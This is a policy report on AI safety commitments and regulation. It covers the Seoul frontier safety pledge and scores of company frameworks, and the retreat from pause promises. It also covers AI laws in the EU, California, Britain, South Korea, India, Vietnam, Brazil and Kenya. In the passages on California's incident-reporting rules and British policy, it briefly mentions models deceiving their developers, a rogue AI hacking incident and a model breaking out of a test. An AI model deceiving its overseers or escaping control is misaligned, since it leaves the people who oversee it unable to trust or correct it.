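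Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Ten of the twelve are among the original sixteen companies, and the other two are Magic and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

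The pledge probably had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks by September 2024, when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted thirteen other companies that intended to. Nine more companies now have one, though some might have written one without the pledge.

Some of the twelve published frameworks omit central requirements of the Seoul pledge. According to METR, only nine include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and only eight say when the company would halt development. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds. Cohere argues that research on risks such as self-replicating AI is still immature, and a company whose models are well behind the frontier has less reason to plan for them. However, the pledge Cohere signed covered such plans.

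### How good the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks against a standard drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, divided the standard into 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. They weighted the criteria by importance and the four areas equally. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

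Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere was last with 8%; the median was 18%. These scores are low, but aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to do some of the same things for AI. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

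The shortfall is largest in governance, where copying the best provisions would yield a score of 75%, while the median is 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies do not need to invent them. In risk analysis, the best available provisions add up to only 39%, which suggests that the necessary methods do not yet exist.

In the Seoul pledge, the companies agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. But Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because most used words such as "severe" without defining them. Nine of the twelve scored zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has listed yet. The median score for safeguards against loss of human control was 6%.

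The scores rate companies' published documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company with well-written documents may outscore a careful one that publishes little. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The scorers could tell whether a company had set a threshold, but not whether the threshold was sensible. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check G42's.

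The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. For its summer edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblower policies and recorded harms. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4.3 is an A+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

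The institute campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that demand. The experts could also weigh the indicators as they liked. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both the index and the SaferAI study, and even they fall well short. The middle rankings differ. Meta's framework scored a point more than Google DeepMind's in the study, but Google DeepMind did much better in the index, which also counts research and testing.

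Seven of the eight companies that were also in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scored lower in the summer. Small changes, such as Anthropic's drop of 0.01, mean little because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65, perhaps partly because it did not return the institute's questionnaire this time.

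### Promises that got weaker

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found that the August version dropped this promise. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace. The next version of its framework changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also began to allow the release of models that add little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

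Anthropic weakened its commitments more but was more open about it. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe, and published a long explanation. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they give reasons in public, so Anthropic followed the procedure while giving up much of what it was meant to protect. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's framework is now at version 3.4, the fifth version since the start of that February.

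The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause promises. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

Companies have a serious argument for making their safeguards depend on what competitors do. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, a company that holds back loses customers and the public gains very little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends flexible thresholds on roughly these grounds. But every company can reason this way about every other. If one relaxes its safeguards, the rest have a reason to follow, and no company's promise then sets a minimum. This is a strong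 reason for a rule that applies to all of them at once.

### From pledge to law

Legislators have started to write such rules and have based them on the frameworks. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. Mistral, which never published a framework for the Seoul pledge, signed the code and so must give the office one. Meta declined to sign. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws that New York and Illinois have since passed. AEI, a free-market think tank, regards compulsory transparency as the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed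 rules to keep up.

The California law assumes that companies know most about their models, so it leaves them to design the safeguards and has the state check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, supports this approach because it produces evidence that later laws can use. It also argues that the law should not be treated as final, and that California needs more capacity to assess models and better information about incidents. Two of the study's contributors have since joined companies that the law covers. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, is at OpenAI.

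Under this kind of law, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less or to make its promises vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A $1 million fine is also small for a company that spends billions on data centres.

The laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, which the Seoul pledge did not. California gives them 15 days and New York 72 hours, but both states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes catastrophic harm and certain cases where a model deceives its developer, but it includes theft of a model or loss of control only if someone is hurt. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the California law did not cover an OpenAI hacking incident,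 and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks the narrow definition was a mistake.

People elsewhere may gain from these laws, since a company that fixes a model for California will usually fix it everywhere. But the reports go to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. A health ministry in Lagos has no right to them, even if the model failed in a Nigerian hospital. According to the Carnegie study, many governments will want reports of serious harm within their borders. To get them, each government would have to pass its own law or negotiate.

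The United States has also acted without any framework. In June 2026 its Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### The institutions that came out of Bletchley

The promise to build a shared scientific understanding led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it, and independent researchers write it with advice from a panel of experts nominated by governments. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit in May 2024, a full one in January 2025 and another in February 2026. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support it, but also allows them to welcome it without acting on it.

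The safety institutes formed their network in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. Kenya was the only developing economy among them. The institutes have run joint tests of models, including in languages other than English. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", much as Britain had renamed its own institute. The testing continued, so the new name alone is poor evidence that they abandoned the work. A bigger limitation is that the network has no power over companies. Its members depend on developers for early access to models unless national law gives them more power.

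### Money for access

Current AI, the Paris platform for public interest AI, began with $400 million in pledges from governments, foundations and companies, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. If it succeeds, it will pay for open data and tools that companies have little reason to provide, such as speech recordings in languages with few wealthy speakers. The initial pledges were less than half a percent of the €109 billion in private investment that Macron had announced.

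In New Delhi, the technology minister, Vaishnaw, said that pledges for AI infrastructure had passed $250 billion. Most of that came from two Indian conglomerates, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Such announcements mix new plans with existing ones, and carrying them out depends on demand, electricity and interest rates staying favourable for years. Even if investors build all of it, Indian data centres would make AI cheaper in Malawi only if someone offered Malawians capacity at a price they could afford.

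The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments cost companies less and might give governments more information. Developers agreed to share anonymous, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can see its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen testing in more languages and cultural settings. Both would help governments decide where to spend money. A ministry could learn, for instance, whether teachers use chatbots more than farmers do, and whether the chatbots answer well in the local language.

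It will be hard to tell whether companies have kept these promises. Microsoft was already publishing estimates of AI use by country before the summit, so another set of figures would not show that the pledge had changed anything. A useful test would be whether companies release previously private data that is detailed enough for a single country to use. For languages, the test would be whether they publish results for each one, including the bad results.

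The New Delhi charter and the two commons contain even less that can be checked. A government can support all three without paying for anything. The commons will matter if people contribute good tools and others use them, and the number of supporting governments doesn't measure either.

### The United Nations and the next summit

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI. An Independent International Scientific Panel is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence without telling governments what to do. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss it. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

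The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027. Its rules provide for a summary by its co-chairs, so it has no more power to bind anyone than the summits have, but it gives every country a say. Developing countries have mostly used the United Nations to ask for help building capacity. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on capacity building, and at the New Delhi summit Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power. That would be over seven times what Current AI started with and about one percent of the infrastructure pledges that Vaishnaw counted.

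The scientific panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report. The panel has a broader mandate, and it has more legitimacy because the whole Assembly chose its members. The report started earlier and concentrates on frontier AI. The two assessments could reinforce each other, but governments could also choose which one to believe.

No summit has opened with a public audit of what governments and companies promised at the previous one, and the Swiss hosts of the Geneva summit in June 2027 don't have to hold one. They could easily do so by asking each Seoul signatory for its framework and its reasons for any changes, and each New Delhi signatory for its usage data and language tests.

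### Control of advanced AI returns to leaders' talks

In the autumn of 2026 national leaders returned to the risk of losing control of AI, mostly outside the summit series. In September Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). He spoke more urgently on 30 November, saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also had in mind a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, which he thought AI tools had probably made possible.

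*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes an agreement called the Manchester Compact and sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept out of the hands of "bad actors". The call for independent checks goes beyond the promises made in Seoul, which let companies decide how far to involve outsiders. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

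This fits Britain's complaint in Paris about security, but so far the Compact is a plan to negotiate. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles. Britain also plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks stall, Britain could have neither an international agreement nor a domestic law.

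In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account stressed human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The talks have so far produced less in writing than any of the four summit declarations, but they involve the two governments that matter most for frontier AI.

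Two leading developers made announcements on the same day as Burnham. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the option of a pause earlier in the year, but only if their main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. On 30 November Anthropic acted alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because smaller-scale research continues.

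OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The companies would need to settle how to measure ability before they could agree on a limit, and antitrust law may restrict what competitors can agree to.

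None of these talks gives developing economies much of a role. China takes part, but as a developer of frontier AI. The G20 includes other developing economies, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, and the African Union has a seat, so the Compact would have a wider membership than the small group of leading countries that some experts wanted for the summits. But the Compact's four guardrails do not address who can afford AI or who can build it. Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries comes closest to helping developing economies, and it could matter a good deal to a government with nobody able to test a frontier model.

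## What the host countries and developing economies put into law

The Manchester Compact that the Prime Minister's Office proposed in November would have AI developers report incidents quickly and allow independent checks. British law doesn't require frontier developers to do either. Other summit hosts also have gaps between their international statements and the rules they enforce. Asking the same questions about each country helps identify these gaps: which systems its rules cover, what a company must do before people use them, who enforces the rules and with what penalties, and how much public money goes toward access.

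### Britain: expertise without powers

Britain has no general AI law. It relies on older laws and regulators for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A bank that screens borrowers with AI must obey financial and data protection rules, but it doesn't have to register or test the system just because the system is AI.

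The reasoning predates ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to a 2022 policy paper under which regulators were to govern the use of AI rather than the technology itself, focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and try guidance before new duties. This approach makes some sense because the same model can be harmless in a video game and dangerous in a hospital, and a medical regulator knows hospitals. But a frontier model can do damage before it reaches any sector, for instance if someone steals it or it breaks out of a test, and then no sector's regulator is clearly responsible.

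The government elected in 2024 promised to fill this gap. By December 2025 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). In September 2026 ministers declined to support the MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligence, though Figueiredo (2026) reported that they might accept narrower measures on national security. That month a spokesperson told Business Quarter that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient".

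Two parliamentary committees think UK law on AI already falls short. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the firms that deploy their systems, even though those firms often have less money and less chance of spotting a fault. It wants an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

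The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concentrates on frontier models and lists ten gaps. For example, nobody has defined which risks are acceptable or has the power to halt a release. Britain has put most of its AI expertise in the AI Security Institute, which was well funded and staffed for a body of its kind in 2025, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But the Institute is not a regulator and sees new models only if developers agree. The regulators with legal powers shared £10 million in 2024 to build up their knowledge of AI. The data protection regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only for misusing personal data.

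Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a clause the British government added to a cybersecurity bill in October 2026 would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Enforcing this power against a California company that refuses would be harder than passing it into law. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain has neither America's direct influence over the industry nor the EU's large market.

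The UK government has decided to seek an international agreement before a domestic law, Business Quarter reports. The best argument for this is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and would find it harder to ignore several governments acting together. But that does not explain all of the delay. Parliament could protect whistleblowers or give injured people a clear route to compensation, two of the ten gaps the committee identified, without an international agreement. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, suggests a simpler reason, that ministers have struggled to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

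### South Korea: a broad law with a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening the country's competitiveness, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). It covers "high-impact" systems, very large models, and generative AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, most AI products fall outside the high-impact category, and AI for national defence is exempt.

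South Korea's AI Basic Act classes a system as high-impact if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area. These areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear plants, biometric evidence in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, transport, public services and the assessment of pupils. Companies must decide for themselves whether their products qualify. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American exporters that a company with a qualifying product needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results, human oversight and proper records. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output.

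The science ministry has interpreted the high-impact category narrowly, excluding systems when a human takes part in the final decision, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. This could exempt many systems, since a bank can have AI score every applicant and an employee approve whatever it recommends. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won argued that one has to check how much the score influenced the result, according to 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026). Kang also said that a bank that built its own screening system could claim the act doesn't cover it, because the act applies to businesses that "provide" AI and the bank provides loans. The bank might then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the AI, which would make it hard for them to challenge its use.

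South Korea's duties for very large models apply only to those that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use cutting-edge technology and could broadly affect people's rights. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the law the first to impose safety duties on frontier AI. That is true only among countries, since the EU's duties for such models began in August 2025 and California's began three weeks before Korea's. Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so its law may miss some models that the EU's rules cover.

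The maximum fine under Korea's AI Framework Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to give notice that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a local representative when a foreign company is required to have one, and disobeying an order to correct a violation. A company that neglects its risk plan can therefore be fined only if it disobeys such an order. The ministry has also suspended fines for at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

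Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, wrote that the draft decree made the law largely symbolic, and that only the country's privacy law could restrain AI companies. The ministry's defence is that firms need time to prepare, and the questions sent to its help desk partly support this. By September 2026 it had received 461 online, including 212 about labelling and 117 about what counts as high-impact (조, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 2026). Some companies were evidently trying to comply despite the suspension, but were still confused eight months after the law began. For example, a company that uses an invisible watermark must also tell users in words that AI made the content, which removes much of the reason for choosing an invisible one.

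Agents, which carry out tasks without a person directing each step, raise harder problems. Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service, speaking at the same seminar as Kang, said the act does too little to divide responsibility between developers and operators, or to compensate victims. Checking an agent's work after it finishes may be too late, but requiring approval at every step defeats the purpose of using an agent. Jung wanted lawmakers to decide which actions need approval in advance, and to study the costs of any new rule before passing it.

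South Korea spends far more on building and spreading AI than it could collect in fines. The OECD puts one government purchase of 13,000 advanced chips at 1.46 trillion won, an average of almost four times the maximum fine per chip. The government's proposed 2027 budget includes 21.3 trillion won for AI and three industrial "mega-projects", according to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026). That includes 3.9 trillion won to buy 10,000 more chips for a Korean frontier model.

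A smaller sum, 250 billion won, will fund a free AI service for all citizens, due to launch in December 2026 (Han and Shin, *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*, 2026). That is less than 5,000 won, or a little over $3, per resident. Three groups of companies will run the service with public money and chips, and from March the groups with more active users will probably get more of the chips. This rewards adoption, but it could lead the companies to neglect people who are expensive to reach. One of the three, SK Telecom, plans to offer its service by phone call and text message for people who are not used to apps. Amendments in force since July also provide support for people at risk of exclusion and have public bodies consider AI products first when buying (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년*, 2026).

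### France: strict rules, later

In France the main AI law is the EU's AI Act. It bans a few practices, requires labels on deepfakes, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. "High-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, will need risk management, good data, records, human oversight and cybersecurity before they go on sale.

Those duties were due to apply in August 2026. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready, and that a firm can't design a product to meet an unfinished standard. But the delay means that a job applicant rejected by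 a faulty system in 2027 will have only older laws to rely on, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation and rules against discrimination.

The Omnibus loosened some rules, but it also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 December 2026. The EU kept to its schedule for the rules that matter most for frontier AI, those on transparency and general-purpose models. EU authorities gained powers to enforce them in August, according to 이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*.

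송 cites an estimate that compliance will cost €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. A small firm with ten such systems would pay almost €300,000 a year. Nobody has yet had to meet these duties, so the real cost could be well above or below the estimate.

The European Commission's AI Office, which has reported having more than 125 staff, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities handle most other systems. In September 2025 the French government proposed dividing this work among its consumer protection, data protection, financial, media and other authorities, with the consumer protection directorate coordinating. France would then rely on sector regulators much as Britain does, but they would all apply the same AI law. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaking the high-risk rules.

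The EU's AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU. College Green Group, a British consultancy, points out that a British company must follow the act when it sells an AI system in Europe. The same is true of a start-up in Nairobi or São Paulo, whose government has no vote on the rules. France has spent money to encourage AI adoption, including €200 million for a 2025 plan to help businesses.

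### India: voluntary principles and a three-hour deadline

India's IT ministry published its non-binding AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, three months before the New Delhi summit. The guidelines say India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer protection cover many of the harms. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They recommend a group to coordinate the ministries, a committee of experts to advise that group, and a national database of AI incidents. The database could be the most useful of these, since a government that regulates through existing laws needs to know where they are failing.

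The ministry was much stricter about synthetic media. New rules took effect on 20 February 2026, the week of the summit. Platforms must prominently label realistic audio, images and video that AI has made or altered, and attach data that helps to trace the source. Large platforms must ask users whether the material they upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. Platforms now have three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or the government orders them to. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

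The argument for a short deadline is that a fake video of a candidate or a riot can do its damage within an afternoon. Critics could object that no platform can properly judge in three hours whether an order is lawful, so the safest course is to delete first. Small platforms without night staff will find the deadline hardest to meet. In response to one industry complaint, the ministry dropped the October draft's requirement that labels cover at least a tenth of an image.

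A new Data Protection Board is responsible for enforcing the data protection law. The government set it up in November 2025 with four members for a country of more than 1.4 billion people. Even with support staff, four members cannot hear many disputes about automated decisions, so a right that the guidelines depend on may be slow to help anyone.

India's best-funded AI policy is subsidised computing. In 2024 the government approved 103.7 billion rupees (then about $1.25 billion) for the five-year IndiaAI Mission and set aside 44% of it for compute. By late 2025 the mission offered start-ups, researchers and students more than 38,000 AI chips at an average of 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The government selects private data centres to provide the chips and pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users, so it does not have to buy the chips itself.

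This makes it easier for Indians to build AI, which is one part of inclusiveness. It does much less for a farmer who needs a good answer in Bhojpuri over a weak connection, unless someone uses the cheap chips to build a tool that gives one. The mission's whole five-year budget is less than a dollar per Indian. South Korea plans to spend more than three times as much per resident on its free AI service in 2027 alone.

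### Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a single AI law, the first of its kind in Southeast Asia, in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. A supplier must classify its own system as high, medium or low risk before releasing it, and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems must also be assessed for compliance, and an approved outside body must assess the types on an official list. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance.

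Vietnam's legislators also used the law to promote AI. It provides for a national AI development fund, vouchers for small firms, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. The law leaves the size of fines to the government. Self-classification saves the ministry from reviewing every product, but a company that underrates its risks will be noticed only if someone checks or something goes wrong. The ministry also has to promote the industry it supervises, as South Korea's does.

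Brazil's Senate passed a stricter bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. It would require suppliers of high-risk systems to assess how those systems affect people's rights. Individuals could ask for an explanation of an automated decision, contest it and have a human review it. Fines could reach 50 million reais or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil. The bill would also make developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which has pleased artists and alarmed technology companies. Until the bill becomes law, Brazilians rely on the narrower protections in the country's data protection act.

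Under the bill, Brazil's national data protection authority would coordinate the sector regulators, which would keep their own responsibilities. The government made a serious start in 2025 by turning the authority into a full regulatory agency and creating 200 specialist posts for it. But the country's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 assigns only about 103 million of its 23 billion reais, less than half a percent, to regulation and governance. More than half is for innovation in business.

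Kenya's AI strategy, published in March 2025, runs to 2030 and puts infrastructure, data and local research first, with governance as a supporting task. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2026 would classify AI systems by risk and create an AI commissioner. For now, the main guardrail is the Data Protection Act of 2019, which gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by machines. Companies can be fined up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower. On paper, the 5 million shilling cap is nearly twice the maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act, and Kenya, unlike South Korea, hasn't suspended its fines.

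Kenya's order of priorities is easy to defend, because a law on high-risk systems achieves little where few people have access to them. But companies can use foreign systems before local infrastructure is built. A Kenyan bank can already rent a credit-scoring model from abroad, and an investigator who wants to examine it may find that the developer has no office in the country. South Korea and Vietnam address this by requiring certain foreign suppliers to have a local representative or contact. South Korea limits the requirement to large suppliers, such as those with a million daily users in the country. A smaller market would need a lower threshold, which might lead some suppliers to leave.

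### One law or rules for each sector

A single AI law gives people one set of definitions and, usually, one authority to complain to. It can also cover products that fit no sector, including frontier models. But it requires a lot of work before it protects anyone. Officials must define risk levels, write guidance, answer questions and keep all of this up to date. South Korea needed a decree, several sets of guidelines and an expert help desk, even though its ministry had deliberately kept the law light.

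Sector-specific rules build on existing institutions. For example, a central bank that inspects lenders can add questions about credit-scoring models to its next inspection. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the British government admitted in its 2021 AI strategy that under this approach regulators may contradict one another and their responsibilities may overlap. Four British regulators had formed a joint forum the year before to deal with such problems. The approach also depends on having competent regulators, so a country without a working medical devices authority could not use it to regulate medical AI.

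Suppose a government can hire twelve people who understand AI. If it assigns one to each of twelve regulators, they will work alone, and any regulator whose specialist resigns will have no AI expertise left. Together in a new AI authority, they could share the work and learn from each other, but they would know little about hospitals or banks and would need the existing regulators' help to get access to them. A small state might do best with a shared technical team that other regulators can call on, and with legal duties only for the few uses that could hurt people most. It could also accept test results from abroad for general hazards and save its own staff for local ones.

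South Korea's general AI law and Britain's reliance on sector regulators are less different than they look. In November 2026, South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). British parliamentary committees, meanwhile, want central coordination of the sector regulators.

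### Where the laws and the speeches differ

The table compares the seven countries in late 2026.

| Country | Status | Main duties before use | Enforcement and largest fine | Public money for building or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No AI law; older laws apply | None that apply to AI in general | Existing regulators; £17.5 million or 4% of turnover for misusing data | £2 billion for a national AI plan in the 2025 spending review |
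| South Korea | Law in force since January 2026; fines suspended for at least a year | Risk plans and oversight for high-impact AI; notices and labels for generative AI | Science ministry; 30 million won | 250 billion won in 2027 for a free AI service |
| France (EU) | Law partly in force; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Risk management, good data, records and oversight for high-risk AI | AI Office and national authorities; €35 million or 7% of turnover | €200 million to help firms adopt AI |
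| India | Voluntary guidelines; labelling rules in force since February 2026 | Labels on realistic synthetic media | IT ministry; loss of immunity for platforms | 103.7 billion rupees over five years |
| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026; older systems have until 2027 | Self-classification; notice to the ministry; assessment if high-risk | Science ministry; fines left to the government | A national AI fund and vouchers for small firms |
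| Brazil | Bill, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Impact assessments for high-risk AI, under the bill | Data protection agency as coordinator; 50 million reais or 2% of revenue, under the bill | 23 billion reais planned for 2024 to 2028 |
| Kenya | Strategy to 2030; Senate bill | Data protection rules only | Data commissioner; 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover | Planned under the strategy |

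The size of a fine is a poor guide to how likely a company is to pay it. A data protection authority with experienced investigators may deter more than a new AI authority that can impose higher fines. The EU has not yet used its largest penalties against a frontier developer.

The hosts' speeches are a poor guide to their laws. Britain put catastrophic risk on the agenda at Bletchley but still cannot order a developer to delay a dangerous model. In Paris, Macron argued that AI needs rules to advance, but the EU then postponed the rules closest to everyday life while keeping those for frontier models. India, by contrast, negotiated a declaration that repeatedly uses the word "voluntary" in the same week that its platforms became subject to a three-hour deadline.

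The gap between what governments declared and what they funded is widest on access. In New Delhi, they wrote about making AI resources available to all countries, yet nearly all the money in the table is for a country's own citizens, researchers and firms. Voters expect this of a national budget, but a country that can't afford chips gains little from what South Korea or India spends at home.

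## Economic models of how fast to adopt a risky technology

AI laws differ on when someone has to check a system. Vietnam requires high-risk systems to be assessed before anyone uses them, while India relies mostly on older laws that apply once a system has done harm. Several economists have studied the broader question of how quickly a society should adopt a technology that is useful but may turn out to be dangerous. In their models, waiting delays the benefits but leaves more time to learn about the danger.

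The results of these models depend mostly on whether people can stop using the technology if it proves harmful, and on how they find out about the harm. Stopping may be impossible for a school system that has already allowed chatbots into every classroom. Harm may come to light as time passes or as others use the technology (learning by waiting), or only through one's own use (learning by use).

### A worked example

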